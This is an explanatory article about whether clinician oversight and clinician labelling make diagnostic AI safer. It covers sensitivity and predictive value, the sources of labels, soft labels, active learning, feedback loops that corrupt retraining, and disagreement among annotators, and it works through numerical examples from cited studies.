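# Whether clinician oversight and labelling make diagnostic AI safer

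## What do clinicians do in a diagnostic AI system, and how is safety measured?

Diagnostic AI is software that takes patient data, such as an X-ray, a night of heart-rate readings or a typed account of symptoms, and returns a judgement about disease. Much of the interest in it comes from the scale of human error. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on the mistakes clinicians and language models share, cites earlier research estimating that diagnostic error kills or permanently disables 795,000 people in the United States each year. Knowable Magazine puts the human error rate for medical images at 3 to 5 percent, or about 40 million errors a year worldwide.

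The software makes mistakes too, and the standard safeguard is to have a clinician check its output. Clinicians also provide the labels the software learns from and read any explanation it displays.

### One chest X-ray, from training to bedside

An image classifier is a model that assigns each picture to a category, such as "pneumonia present" or "pneumonia absent". To build this one, developers start with a large archive of old chest X-rays. Each X-ray needs a label stating its category. The label usually comes from a radiologist, who either read the X-ray for this purpose or wrote a report years ago from which the developers extract the label. During training, the model outputs a probability of pneumonia for an X-ray, and a program compares it with the label and adjusts the model's internal settings to bring the next output a little closer to the label. After many rounds, the model reproduces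 the labels well, including any mistake the radiologists made consistently.

The developers keep some labelled films back as a test set. They score the model's answers on those films against a reference standard, which is often the clinicians' answers. In those cases, the developers use the same kind of human judgement to train the model and to test it.

A new patient arrives with a cough and a fever. The model returns a probability of 0.87 for the film, which is above the hospital's threshold, so the software flags it. A radiologist looks at the film and the flag, then accepts or rejects the finding before it affects treatment. This is clinician oversight, which regulators widely expect. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, says the clinician changes from decision-maker to reviewer and serves as the "final filter". The agency adds that this arrangement assumes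 people review AI output consistently and well, and that they do not always do so.

The software may show an explanation with its flag, typically a heat map laid over the image. Radiologists need some explanation because most image models are neural networks, which give a result without reasons. A radiologist who sees nothing in a flagged area cannot easily tell whether the software is wrong or the sign is too faint to see.

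When a radiologist wrongly accepts one of the model's flags, the mistake harms one patient, but a systematic error in the training labels can affect every patient whose film the model later reads.

### Which systems are in use

Most diagnostic AI systems are image classifiers. Of the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025, 1,059 (78%) were for radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026). The FDA told MedTech Dive, a trade news site, that the total has since passed 1,500. Some of these devices do not diagnose and only move urgent scans to the front of the queue.

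A second type of system monitors measurements over time and raises an alert when a patient seems to be deteriorating. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which more than half of US hospitals have deployed to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The nurse or doctor who receives an alert has no image to reread, so they review it by deciding whether to examine the patient, order tests or carry on.

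The newest diagnostic AI systems are language models that take text and return a list of possible diseases, often with a plan. The FDA has authorised no device that uses generative AI (models that produce text or images). It has granted "breakthrough" status to tools that draft chest X-ray reports, but that status is not permission to sell them. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for public comment on how it should assess generative AI devices. Much of the evidence therefore comes from experiments and small deployments. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) had a language model interview actors playing patients and draft a note and a message. A physician edited and signed these before any advice went out. Alan Health's chatbot Mo, which is already in service, is more tightly controlled, and a physician must rate each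 reply within 15 minutes, according to *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026).

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a model classifies as positive. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it classifies as negative. Suppose 10,000 people have a chest X-ray, 100 of them have the disease, and the model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

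| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model positive | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Model negative | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The model finds 90 cases, misses 10 and raises 495 false alarms. Its positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, is 90 out of 585, or about 15%. This value is low even though the model's sensitivity and specificity are both at least 90%, because healthy people outnumber sick ones by 99 to 1, and even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than true findings.

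The share of positives that are real depends on the setting, even with the same model. If 2,000 of the 10,000 had the disease, as might happen in an emergency department, the model would find 1,800 cases and raise 400 false alarms, so 82% of its positives would be real. A perfect radiologist would reject more than five in every six flags in the first setting, but fewer than one in five in the second.

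Negative predictive value is the share of people with a negative result who are healthy, here 9,405 out of 9,415, or 99.9%. A high value can mislead when a disease is rare. A program that called all 10,000 people healthy would score 99% and detect none of the sick ones. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review of 21 studies, reports that the high negative predictive values in published results depend on how common the disease is and occur alongside reduced sensitivity for subtle abnormalities.

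Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold. Lowering it lets the model find more disease but raises more false alarms. To compare models without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

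Systems in hospitals can perform much worse than the example. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the Epic Sepsis Model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%, and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

### Why accuracy is not yet safety

The table shows how many errors the model made, but not how they affected patients. Of the ten people whose disease the model missed, one may return a week later much sicker, another may get the right diagnosis from a blood test the same afternoon, and another may die. Most of the 495 false alarms lead only to a second look, but some lead to a further scan or a needless biopsy, and a lung biopsy carries risks. Time radiologists spend on false alarms also makes other patients wait longer. Two models with identical sensitivity and specificity can differ in all of these effects.

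Accuracy figures may also leave out patients for whom a system did not work at all. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, a systematic review, describes a glaucoma detector in Australian general practice that had 65% sensitivity and 94.6% specificity among 277 participants with usable images. Those figures exclude a substantial proportion of the people recruited, because the clinic never got a usable image for them. The same review covers a randomised trial that measured something closer to patient benefit, the rate of new diagnoses. AI reading of electrocardiograms raised new diagnoses of a weakly pumping heart from 1.6% to 2.1%. Extra diagnoses are a good sign, but they help patients only if effective treatment follows.

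Mortality is the plainest outcome, but few studies are large enough to detect a change in it. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied over 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, as one hospital system introduced an FDA-authorised detector in stages. Nearly 400 radiologists read the scans. Their monthly workloads nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change. That is some reassurance about the extra volume, though mortality would not capture a missed clot that sent a patient back to hospital but was not fatal. The radiologists agreed with 84% of the detector's positive findings, and their rejection rate fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the detector was right, or they may have stopped checking, and the fall alone does not show which.

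Few studies of diagnostic AI measure patient outcomes. Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 34 of the 1,357 authorised devices to a registered trial, and only three to a trial whose main measure was a patient outcome such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Of the 34 trials, 28 measured accuracy or another stand-in for patient outcomes. This is partly because most devices reach the US market by a route that requires the maker to show "substantial equivalence" to an existing product, which makers can often do without a trial. The true number may be higher than three, because the search relied on device names and on trial numbers in FDA summaries and could have missed independent trials. But the radiology review of 21 studies also found none that assessed patient outcomes, so the shortage is not an artefact of one search.

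An average can hide harm to a particular group. In the earlier example of 100 people with the disease, suppose that 90 belong to a majority group and ten to a minority. If the model finds 84 of the 90 and six of the ten, overall sensitivity is 90%, but it is 93% for the majority and 60% for the minority. A person in the minority group is six times as likely to have the disease missed. Ten cases are far too few to measure a rate reliably, so a trial has to plan its recruitment to include enough cases from the subgroup.

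Abulibdeh and colleagues found 34 trials, of which only nine reported any subgroup analysis; three covered race or ethnicity and none covered language. Among 691 devices cleared up to 2023, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found demographic details for 31. These figures don't show how often particular patient groups are harmed, but they mean that clinicians and patients would usually have no way of seeing that harm.

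### Two comparisons that answer different questions

A trial that compares clinicians using an AI with clinicians working alone tests whether the AI helps clinicians. To test whether oversight adds safety, a trial has to compare clinicians using the AI with the AI alone. The two comparisons can give opposite impressions of the same tool.

A 2024 trial of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, shows how. As *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports it, physicians with access to the model had a median diagnostic-reasoning score of 76%, against 74% for physicians without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 92%. On the first comparison, the tool did little for the physicians. On the second, the physicians' involvement went with a much lower score than the tool reached unaided. (A reasoning score is not a safety record, of course. A model could score 92% and still make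 the occasional dangerous error that any physician would stop.)

*RareLens* (2026), which describes a language model for rare diseases, found that the model substantially improved physicians' performance, but that physicians using it still did worse than the model alone. A report comparing physicians with and without the model would be right to call this a success, but that comparison gives no evidence in favour of oversight.

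The pattern also appears outside medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. The combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than the human alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two partners. Combining them produced a gain of 0.46 when the human was the better partner and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was. If this carries over to diagnosis, a review step that once added safety could stop doing so as the models improve, even if clinicians behave the same way.

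A qualified reviewer can make results worse by rejecting correct flags. If a radiologist reviewing the 585 flags rejects 400 of the 495 false alarms but also nine of the 90 real cases, positive predictive value rises from 15% to 46%, while sensitivity falls from 90% to 81%. A single accuracy score would clearly improve, but whether patients are safer depends on how nine more missed cases weigh against 400 fewer needless work-ups, which varies by disease.

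A radiologist who looks only at flagged films will never see the ten cases the model missed. One who reads every film can catch some of them if the radiologist and the model make different mistakes, a condition central to the argument of *Complementary Vulnerabilities*. Suppose the radiologist also misses one case in ten. Both will miss about one of the model's ten if their errors are unrelated, but all ten if faint or hidden disease causes them to miss the same cases.

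Most studies focus on comparing clinicians who use AI with clinicians who don't. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published up to October 2025, 88 of them on diagnostic interpretation. Of those 88, 67 made this comparison, and more than half of the 67 (36) also reported how the AI did alone. About 86% of the studies reported positive findings, but that result compares human-AI teams with human-only practice, so it cannot support a claim about oversight. A typical example is *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation in which physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with AI suggestions and 62.3% without. This 12-point gain is evidence that the copilot helps physicians, but not that physicians are an effective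 check on the copilot.

Other designs fit neither comparison. Vedadi and colleagues compared their language model with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and early-career physicians, with an experienced physician overseeing every group. The model's group produced better final decisions, but because every group was supervised, the study does not measure what supervision contributed. Some trials are impossible to classify. *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (2026) describes a registry entry with no information on whether a health professional reviewed the trial's letters before they were sent.

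Some researchers think the comparison with AI alone is irrelevant. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that what matters for clinical practice is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians alone, since AI supports their decisions and regulators require human oversight anyway. This is right for a hospital deciding whether to buy a tool, because its radiologists are staying and it needs to know whether the tool will help them. The argument fails when somebody accepts a weaker tool on the grounds that a clinician will catch its errors. A trial without an AI-only result cannot test whether the clinician's review improves on the AI's own performance.

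## How do clinicians' labels and corrections train a classifier?

Developers can pay clinicians to read each case again, use software to extract labels from old reports, or take labels from a biopsy or a later outcome.

### Where the labels come from

Fresh reading is slow and expensive. Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026), in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, recruited 17 chest radiologists from ten institutions to check suggested labels on 1,000 X-rays, with three radiologists checking each one, and ended up with a test set of 200. Training archives can hold hundreds of thousands of X-rays, so developers tend to use fresh readings only for test sets and smaller projects. The typical error comes from missing context, because someone labelling an X-ray for research rarely has the patient's history or a recent earlier X-ray, and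 a faint shadow can be hard to interpret without them.

Software can extract labels far more cheaply from the millions of written reports that hospitals already own. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known extractor, built for an archive of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. The software uses hand-written rules to search each report's summary for phrases that radiologists had listed for 14 observations, such as fluid around the lungs, and to classify each mention. "No evidence of" makes a mention negative, "may represent" makes it uncertain, and a mention that matches no rule counts as positive. One positive mention outweighs any number of uncertain ones, and an observation that the report never mentions stays blank.

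Uncertain labels are too common to discard automatically. For consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), the software marked 12.8% of studies uncertain and only 6.8% positive. Irvin and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of network in five ways: ignoring the uncertain labels, counting them all as negative, counting them all as positive, replacing them with probabilities from an earlier model, or making "uncertain" a third category. They compared the results on 200 studies that three radiologists had read.

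For atelectasis, a partly collapsed lung, counting uncertain labels as positive gave an AUROC of 0.858, against 0.811 for counting them as negative. For an enlarged heart, treating them as a third category did best, at 0.854 against 0.828 for ignoring them. For consolidation, counting them as positive gave the lowest score, although chance could explain the differences there. Atelectasis and consolidation probably differed because radiologists often write "atelectasis versus consolidation", and the radiologists who read the films often settled on atelectasis. The phrase therefore meant that atelectasis was probably present and consolidation was probably absent.

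Language models have since removed much of the error in extracting labels from reports. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to relabel 24,434 chest CT reports, and the new labels matched the archive's existing ones 96.4% of the time. Radiologists reviewed 97 of the general mismatches and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 72. Uncertainty is still harder to extract. *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025) used the older GPT-4o to label reports of arm and shoulder X-rays. GPT-4o's labels were 98.1% to 99.0% accurate, but the model found only some of the cases that human readers had marked uncertain.

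Even a perfectly read report can be a poor label for the image. In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) compared radiologists' labels of 500 X-ray studies based on the reports with those based on the images. Average kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how they counted uncertain findings. Some of the disagreement arose because the people labelling reports left a general category blank whenever they had ticked a more specific one. Reports also systematically omitted some findings. In 101 studies, the image readers saw an enlarged heart but the report label was negative, partly because radiologists often don't mention an unchanged heart in intensive-care reports. Reports could also include findings that the image readers did not see. For example, a radiologist who had the previous film might write "decreased" fluid where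 a reader with only the current film would see none.

Better text extraction does not close this gap. Wei and colleagues used two language models to extract suggested labels from reports, but most of the radiologists did not fully agree with the labels for 619 of the 1,000 films. That figure overstates the error rate, since "agree mostly" counted as disagreement and the sample had a high share of films with several findings, but the result is still far from 99%.

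Errors in extracted labels also distort the scoring of a model, a problem that *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) examines by simulation. Suppose a rare disease affects 100 of 10,000 people, and a labeller finds all of them but wrongly labels 2% of the healthy people as ill. Of its 298 positive labels, 198 are wrong. Scored against these labels, a perfect classifier that flags only the 100 ill people would have a measured sensitivity of 34%.

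A biopsy gets closer to the disease itself. *Radiological staging clinical decision support model for rectal cancer lymph node metastasis* shows why developers might want one. Three radiologists judged from MRI whether rectal cancer had reached the lymph nodes in 50 cases. Compared with later pathology results, the radiologists were right in 50% to 62% of cases, and their majority vote was right in 54%. Their specificity was only 34% to 55%, so they mostly erred by calling healthy nodes cancerous, and a classifier trained on their labels would learn to make the same mistake.

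Biopsies are expensive and carry risks, so doctors usually take them only from patients they already suspect of having the disease. A training set built from biopsies contains few ordinary healthy people and none of the patients whose disease nobody suspected. The needle can also miss the tumour. Later outcomes, such as death or a diagnosis of sepsis, cost little to record, but they take time to appear and treatment can change them.

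### One training step, with numbers

A simple pneumonia classifier multiplies each feature of an image by a weight, adds the results to get a number *z*, and converts *z* into a probability of pneumonia, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Real image networks have millions of weights in many layers, but training adjusts them on the same principle. Suppose the classifier outputs *p* = 0.60 for a training film that shows pneumonia.

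The program then compares *p* with the label *y* by computing the cross-entropy loss:

*L* = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

A hard label is either 1 or 0. When *y* = 1, the second term is zero and the loss is −ln 0.60, or 0.51. An output of 0.99 would have given a loss of 0.01. A soft label can be anywhere between 0 and 1. If two of three radiologists read the film as pneumonia, *y* is 0.67 and both terms contribute to the loss.

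To reduce the loss, the program has to know which way to move each weight. In this simple classifier, the slope of the loss with respect to *z* is just *p* − *y*, which gives the update

new *w* = *w* − η(*p* − *y*)*x*

where *x* is the value of the feature and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Let the feature be haziness at the base of the lung, with a value of 2 and a weight of 0.50, and let η be 0.1. The last column below holds every other weight fixed.

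| Label on the film | Loss | *p* − *y* | New weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard and correct (*y* = 1) | 0.51 | −0.40 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Soft (*y* = 0.67) | 0.65 | −0.07 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Hard and wrong (*y* = 0) | 0.92 | +0.60 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

The wrong label lowers the weight on haziness, which is a real sign of pneumonia, so the classifier will give the next hazy film a lower probability. It changes the weight by 0.12, compared with 0.08 for the correct label, because the change grows with the gap between output and label. At an output of 0.95, a wrong label changes the weight 19 times as much as a correct one.

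Random labelling mistakes do limited damage because correct labels on similar films outnumber them. If 5% of clear pneumonia films carry the wrong label at random, the model's output for such films settles near 0.95, and it still ranks them above healthy ones. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) cites earlier work showing that a developer who can estimate the error rate can reweight the loss to compensate.

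Consistent labelling mistakes do more harm than random ones. If intensive-care reports regularly leave out enlarged hearts, many of the wrong labels will be on similar-looking films that show tubes, wires and a patient lying down. Training then lowers the probability the classifier assigns to an enlarged heart whenever those features appear, and adding more films from the same source reinforces the error.

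### What soft labels change

With a hard label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the output approaches 1, even on a film the radiologists disagreed on. With a soft label of 0.67, the loss is lowest at 0.67, so training moves the output toward that value instead of toward 1. This is expected to improve calibration, which is how closely the model's probabilities match how often it is right. Of the films that a well-calibrated model scores at 0.80, about 80% have the disease.

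Matton, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying Phonotrauma Severity from Vocal Fold Images with Soft Ordinal Regression*, compared two ways of training a classifier on clinicians' ratings. They used images from 214 people, most of whom had vocal-fold damage. Three surgeons rated 151 of the images for severity. The researchers trained one network on the surgeons' most common rating for each image (a hard label) and an otherwise identical one on the share of surgeons who chose each rating (a soft label). Soft labels cut the calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.17 to 0.10. Accuracy was 74% with hard labels and 72% with soft ones, a difference well within the variation between test rounds.

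Developers can also soften labels without asking more clinicians. Label smoothing, which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes, takes a small share ε of the probability away from the labelled category and spreads it evenly over all *C* categories:

*q*(*i*) = (1 − ε)·1[*i* = *k*] + ε/*C*

Here *k* is the labelled category, and the bracket equals 1 for that category and 0 for the others. With two categories and ε = 0.1, every hard label becomes 0.95 and 0.05, whether the film was obvious or borderline. Matton and colleagues tried a related method that gives more of the probability to neighbouring grades of severity. Its calibration error was 0.20 or 0.26, depending on the version, worse than with plain hard labels. The gain seems to have come from the surgeons' actual ratings, although a single small dataset is too little evidence to be sure.

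*Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) found a bigger improvement on everyday images that each had many annotators. The calibration error was 0.019 with soft labels and 0.082 with the majority vote. When there were only a few annotators, training on each annotator's answer as a separate hard label worked better than averaging the answers into a soft label. Medical datasets often have three readers or fewer, so the result for few annotators is probably the relevant one for hospitals.

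### Choosing which cases clinicians label

Clinicians' time is limited, so developers also have to choose which cases to send them. In active learning, developers label a small starting set, train the model on it and run the model on the unlabelled cases. The software picks the cases on which the model is least certain, such as those with outputs near 0.5, and a clinician labels them. The developers then retrain and repeat. This could save labels because the update rule hardly changes the weights when the model is confident and the clinician agrees. For example, if the output is 0.99 and the clinician labels the case 1, *p* − *y* is −0.01.

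In *Deep Active Learning for Lung Disease Severity Classification from Chest X-rays*, Gabriel, Zandehshahvar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model needs fewer labelled films if software picks the ones it is least certain about. They used 2,199 X-rays from patients with COVID-19, which radiologists had already labelled, and revealed the labels 20 at a time. With films chosen this way, the model needed 9.2% of the training set (roughly 150 films) to match the accuracy of training on the full set (about 92%). With randomly chosen films, it needed 17.9%. Over ten runs, the difference fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.061).

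Accuracy was a lenient measure here, since a classifier that called every film abnormal would have scored 86%. A stricter measure is the average of the sensitivities for normal and abnormal films. To match training on all the films by that measure, active learning needed 16% of them and random selection needed 60%.

Some strategies for selecting which examples to label can require more labels than choosing at random. Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *How Many Labels Are Enough?*, compared nine strategies on four sets of medical images, using a short pilot to estimate how many labels each would need. To reach 95% accuracy on brain-tumour scans, one uncertainty-based strategy needed about 880 labels, random choice needed 1,800, and a strategy meant to cover the full range of images needed 3,099. *Comparison of active learning algorithms in classifying head computed tomography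 reports* found a similar pattern with text. Choosing reports the classifier was uncertain about cut the labels needed by 15% to 41%, while choosing reports by their distance from others did worse than random choice.

Counting labels can also make active learning look more efficient than it is, since difficult cases take longer to label. In *nnActive* (2025), a benchmark in which the model outlines structures in 3D scans, every active-learning method beat purely random selection. But the methods picked regions with more of the relevant tissue, which probably required more drawing per request. A simple random rule that also favoured such regions was hard to beat.

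### Overrides, region marks and preferences

Once a model is in use, clinicians correct it as part of their ordinary work, and a developer can log the corrections. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, radiologists had one button to agree with the AI's output and another to disagree, and the hospital side passed their responses to the developer. The developer updated the model over the same period, but the updates included changes to the architecture and fixes to the code, so any improvement could have come from those changes. Measuring the effect of the responses would require comparing two copies of the model, one retrained with them and one without.

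A developer learns little from a click on "disagree", because the radiologist may have seen a false alarm or may know something about the patient that the model was never given. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes sorting overrides by five causes: context, clinical judgement, workflow, protocol and the clinician's own capability. Only some of these overrides are evidence that the model was wrong. If a doctor rejects a correct recommendation because the clinic can't carry it out that day, and the developer records the case as a model error, the label is wrong.

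The radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted to mark where an error was as well as that it had happened. They complained of false alarms that kept coming back, set off by nipple shadows and by the leads of heart monitors. A developer can use such marks in training by adding a penalty to the loss:

total loss = cross-entropy + λ × (sum of squared attributions outside the marked region)

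An attribution is a score for how much a pixel contributed to the output, such as how far the output would move if the pixel changed slightly. If a radiologist outlines the lung and the model relies on a monitor lead outside the outline, the penalty is large, and the update reduces the weights that respond to the lead. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to errors in the predicted label.

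The penalty misses a lead that crosses the lung, because the lead is inside the outline. It can also discourage the model from using real evidence outside the outline, such as an enlarged heart that helps to explain fluid in the lungs. The method depends on the attributions accurately reflecting what the model used. Radiologists in the interviews would like to give this kind of feedback, but the interviews included no training experiment, so they aren't evidence that it makes a model more accurate.

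Systems that write text need another kind of feedback, since a draft report can be poor in many ways and seldom has a single correct version. Developers show a clinician two drafts and record which one the clinician prefers. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each draft a score *r*. The standard formula, known as Bradley–Terry, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

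P(clinician prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that the clinician prefers A is 73%. When the clinician does prefer A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, and training widens the gap between the scores. The developers then adjust the writing model so that its drafts score higher. They learn more from an edited draft than from a choice between two, because they can see what the clinician wanted instead.

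Training on clinicians' preferences rewards whatever they like, which may be brevity or a confident tone as well as accuracy. *Learning from Disagreement* describes another hazard, which it calls suppression bias. Clinicians may often override recommendations that are correct but difficult to carry out, and a model trained directly on those overrides would stop making such recommendations. The paper proposes estimating each clinician's capability alongside the reward, so that an override counts for less when the clinician lacks the skill or equipment to follow the recommendation. The design is plausible, but the paper offers it as a framework. Only a comparison with ordinary training could show whether patients would get better recommendations.

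### How feedback spoils itself

Feedback is most useful when the clinician reached an answer independently of the model, which often doesn't happen in a hospital that uses the model every day.

Suppose a classifier misses faint fractures. A radiologist sees no flag, looks less closely and reports no fracture. Software extracts a negative label from that report, and the next version of the classifier trains on the mistake as if a radiologist had confirmed it. The override log has the same weakness. A developer who used acceptances as labels would read the falling rejection rate in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study as an improvement in the blood-clot detector, whatever the real cause of the fall.

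The 18 clinicians in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* mostly recognised when software had filled in a wrong label, and the study concluded that such suggestions were unlikely to add much bias. But the clinicians also took less initiative, which could matter a good deal when the software's main fault is leaving things out.

A classifier retrained partly on its own labels can become more biased even as its accuracy rises. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) repeatedly retrained an image classifier on a growing collection of pictures, some of which the classifier had labelled itself. When it labelled 80% of the new pictures, its tendency to call too many of them dogs grew by 0.8% over 90 rounds, while its accuracy rose by 1.6% because it had more data. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed this drift, though it was small and the pictures were not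 medical.

Predictions can also change what happens to the patient. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a hypothetical example in which each step follows from ordinary practice. A patient has severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, and a model puts the chance of survival at 9%. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients with a chance of at least 10%, so this patient does not get it and dies. The death goes into the record as a correct prediction. After retraining, the model gives similar patients an even lower chance.

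The opposite loop occurs when an alert works. Suppose a model raises alerts for 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without help, and prompt treatment saves 40 of the 60. The record shows 20 patients who deteriorated and 80 who did not, so the alert's predictive value appears to be 20% when it was really 60%. The 40 successes also go into the next training set labelled "did not deteriorate", and each one lowers the weight the model gives to the signs that triggered the alert. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this kind of loop self-negating and the kind in the ECMO example self-fulfilling.

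Vaid and colleagues simulated the effect in 2023 with records from 130,000 critical-care admissions at two US institutions. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining on data that its own use had altered. A new mortality model, built after a kidney-injury model had been in service, lost 8% to 15%. When the two models ran together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. The study simulated how care changed in response to the predictions, so it shows that the damage can be large but doesn't measure it in any particular hospital.

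Retraining can improve a model when its predictions haven't affected the outcomes it is trained on. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* replayed emergency visits from 2018 to 2023 and found that retraining every six months raised the average AUROC from 0.875 to 0.893. Because these were past visits, the model's predictions changed nobody's care, and retraining only had to keep up with changes in the patients and the hospital. This result is compatible with that of Vaid and colleagues, who studied models whose predictions had altered the outcomes the models were later trained on.

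In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) argues that if part of what a model predicts does not depend on the model, that part can stabilise such loops, even when the model's own influence is much larger. A biopsy result is a fair medical example, because the software's prediction doesn't change whether the tissue is cancerous. The argument is mathematical and doesn't establish how many independent labels a hospital would need.

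A hospital first has to know which patient records the model has influenced. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* reports that the researchers who ran the 2023 simulation recommended tracking every patient whose care a prediction had influenced. A hospital could also withhold the alerts for a random group of patients and use their outcomes to check how often the model was right. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) points out that this approach has ethical and clinical limits. Withholding a sepsis alert, for example, could delay treatment.

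In imaging, a safer option is available: radiologists can label a sample of films without seeing the model's output, while the patients' care continues as usual. This costs more than extracting labels from existing reports, but a report is weak evidence of whether the model's flag was right if its author had seen that flag.

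## What happens when the clinicians who label the data disagree?

Radiologists who label films without seeing the model's output can't copy its mistakes, but they still disagree with one another. The developer must then decide which answer the model should learn. Such disagreement is common. In *AI-assisted assessment of bowel preparation from patient-generated images for pre-procedure triage*, three raters graded 1,018 photographs that showed whether patients' bowels were clear enough for a procedure. All three agreed on 480 of them (47%), and a two-to-one vote settled nearly all the rest. If only the final label is kept, nobody can tell which labels were contested.

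### Eleven consultants, eleven models

In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) examined how this kind of disagreement affects models trained on the labels. Eleven intensive-care consultants at the Queen Elizabeth University Hospital in Glasgow each labelled the same 60 cases on a scale from A (fairly stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). Each case was an hourly snapshot of six variables: heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen, the concentration of oxygen the patient was breathing, and the doses of adrenaline and noradrenaline, two drugs that support the circulation.

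The researchers trained 11 models that differed only in which consultant had labelled the training data. They then ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern. Half of the records came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died there.

To compare the models' answers they used kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

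κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of cases on which two raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two radiologists each call 10 of 100 films positive and agree on 90 films. If each had picked 10 positives at random, they would have agreed on about 82, so kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. This version, Cohen's kappa, compares two raters. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among a larger group.

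Cohen's kappa averaged 0.255 across all pairs of models, ranging from −0.01, which is chance agreement, to 0.48. The models agreed less on patients who were about to leave intensive care (Fleiss' kappa 0.174) than on patients who were about to die (0.267). These figures describe the models' outputs, not the consultants' own labels. Fleiss' kappa was 0.383 on the 60 Glasgow cases and 0.236 on the Bern records, so some of the disagreement probably came from applying models trained on so few cases to a new hospital.

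The usual remedy is to train on the majority label. A model trained on the consultants' most common rating for each case scored 0.254 on the Bern records, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then tested how learnable each consultant's labels were by training a model on some of that consultant's ratings and using it to predict the rest. Scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.77. When they took a majority vote only among consultants whose labels scored above 0.70, the resulting model scored 0.438 on the Bern records.

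That is a large improvement, but from a very low base. With one answer per record, micro-averaged F1 equals the share of records classified correctly, so tossing a coin between "discharged" and "died" would have scored 0.5. The models scored lower than that because they often answered B, C or D, when only A counted as correct for a survivor and only E for a death. Two of the three consultants with highly learnable labels also had the models that correctly identified the most discharges. The selective vote may therefore have scored higher partly because it gave more extreme ratings.

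A second test supports this suspicion. The researchers gave the models five hours of readings per patient and, in one version, counted an average rating of C or better as a discharge. In that version, the selective vote did only slightly better than the full one, and across the consultants, more learnable labels tended to go with worse model performance (a correlation of −0.51).

Learnable labels aren't necessarily correct. A model could perfectly learn the ratings of a consultant who gave every patient a C. Two of the Glasgow consultants whose ratings were most learnable disagreed sharply. One rated six of the 60 patients E and two C, while the other rated one E and 22 C. Sixty cases are too few to establish a general rule, and Sylolypavan and colleagues call for a larger study with more balanced ratings.

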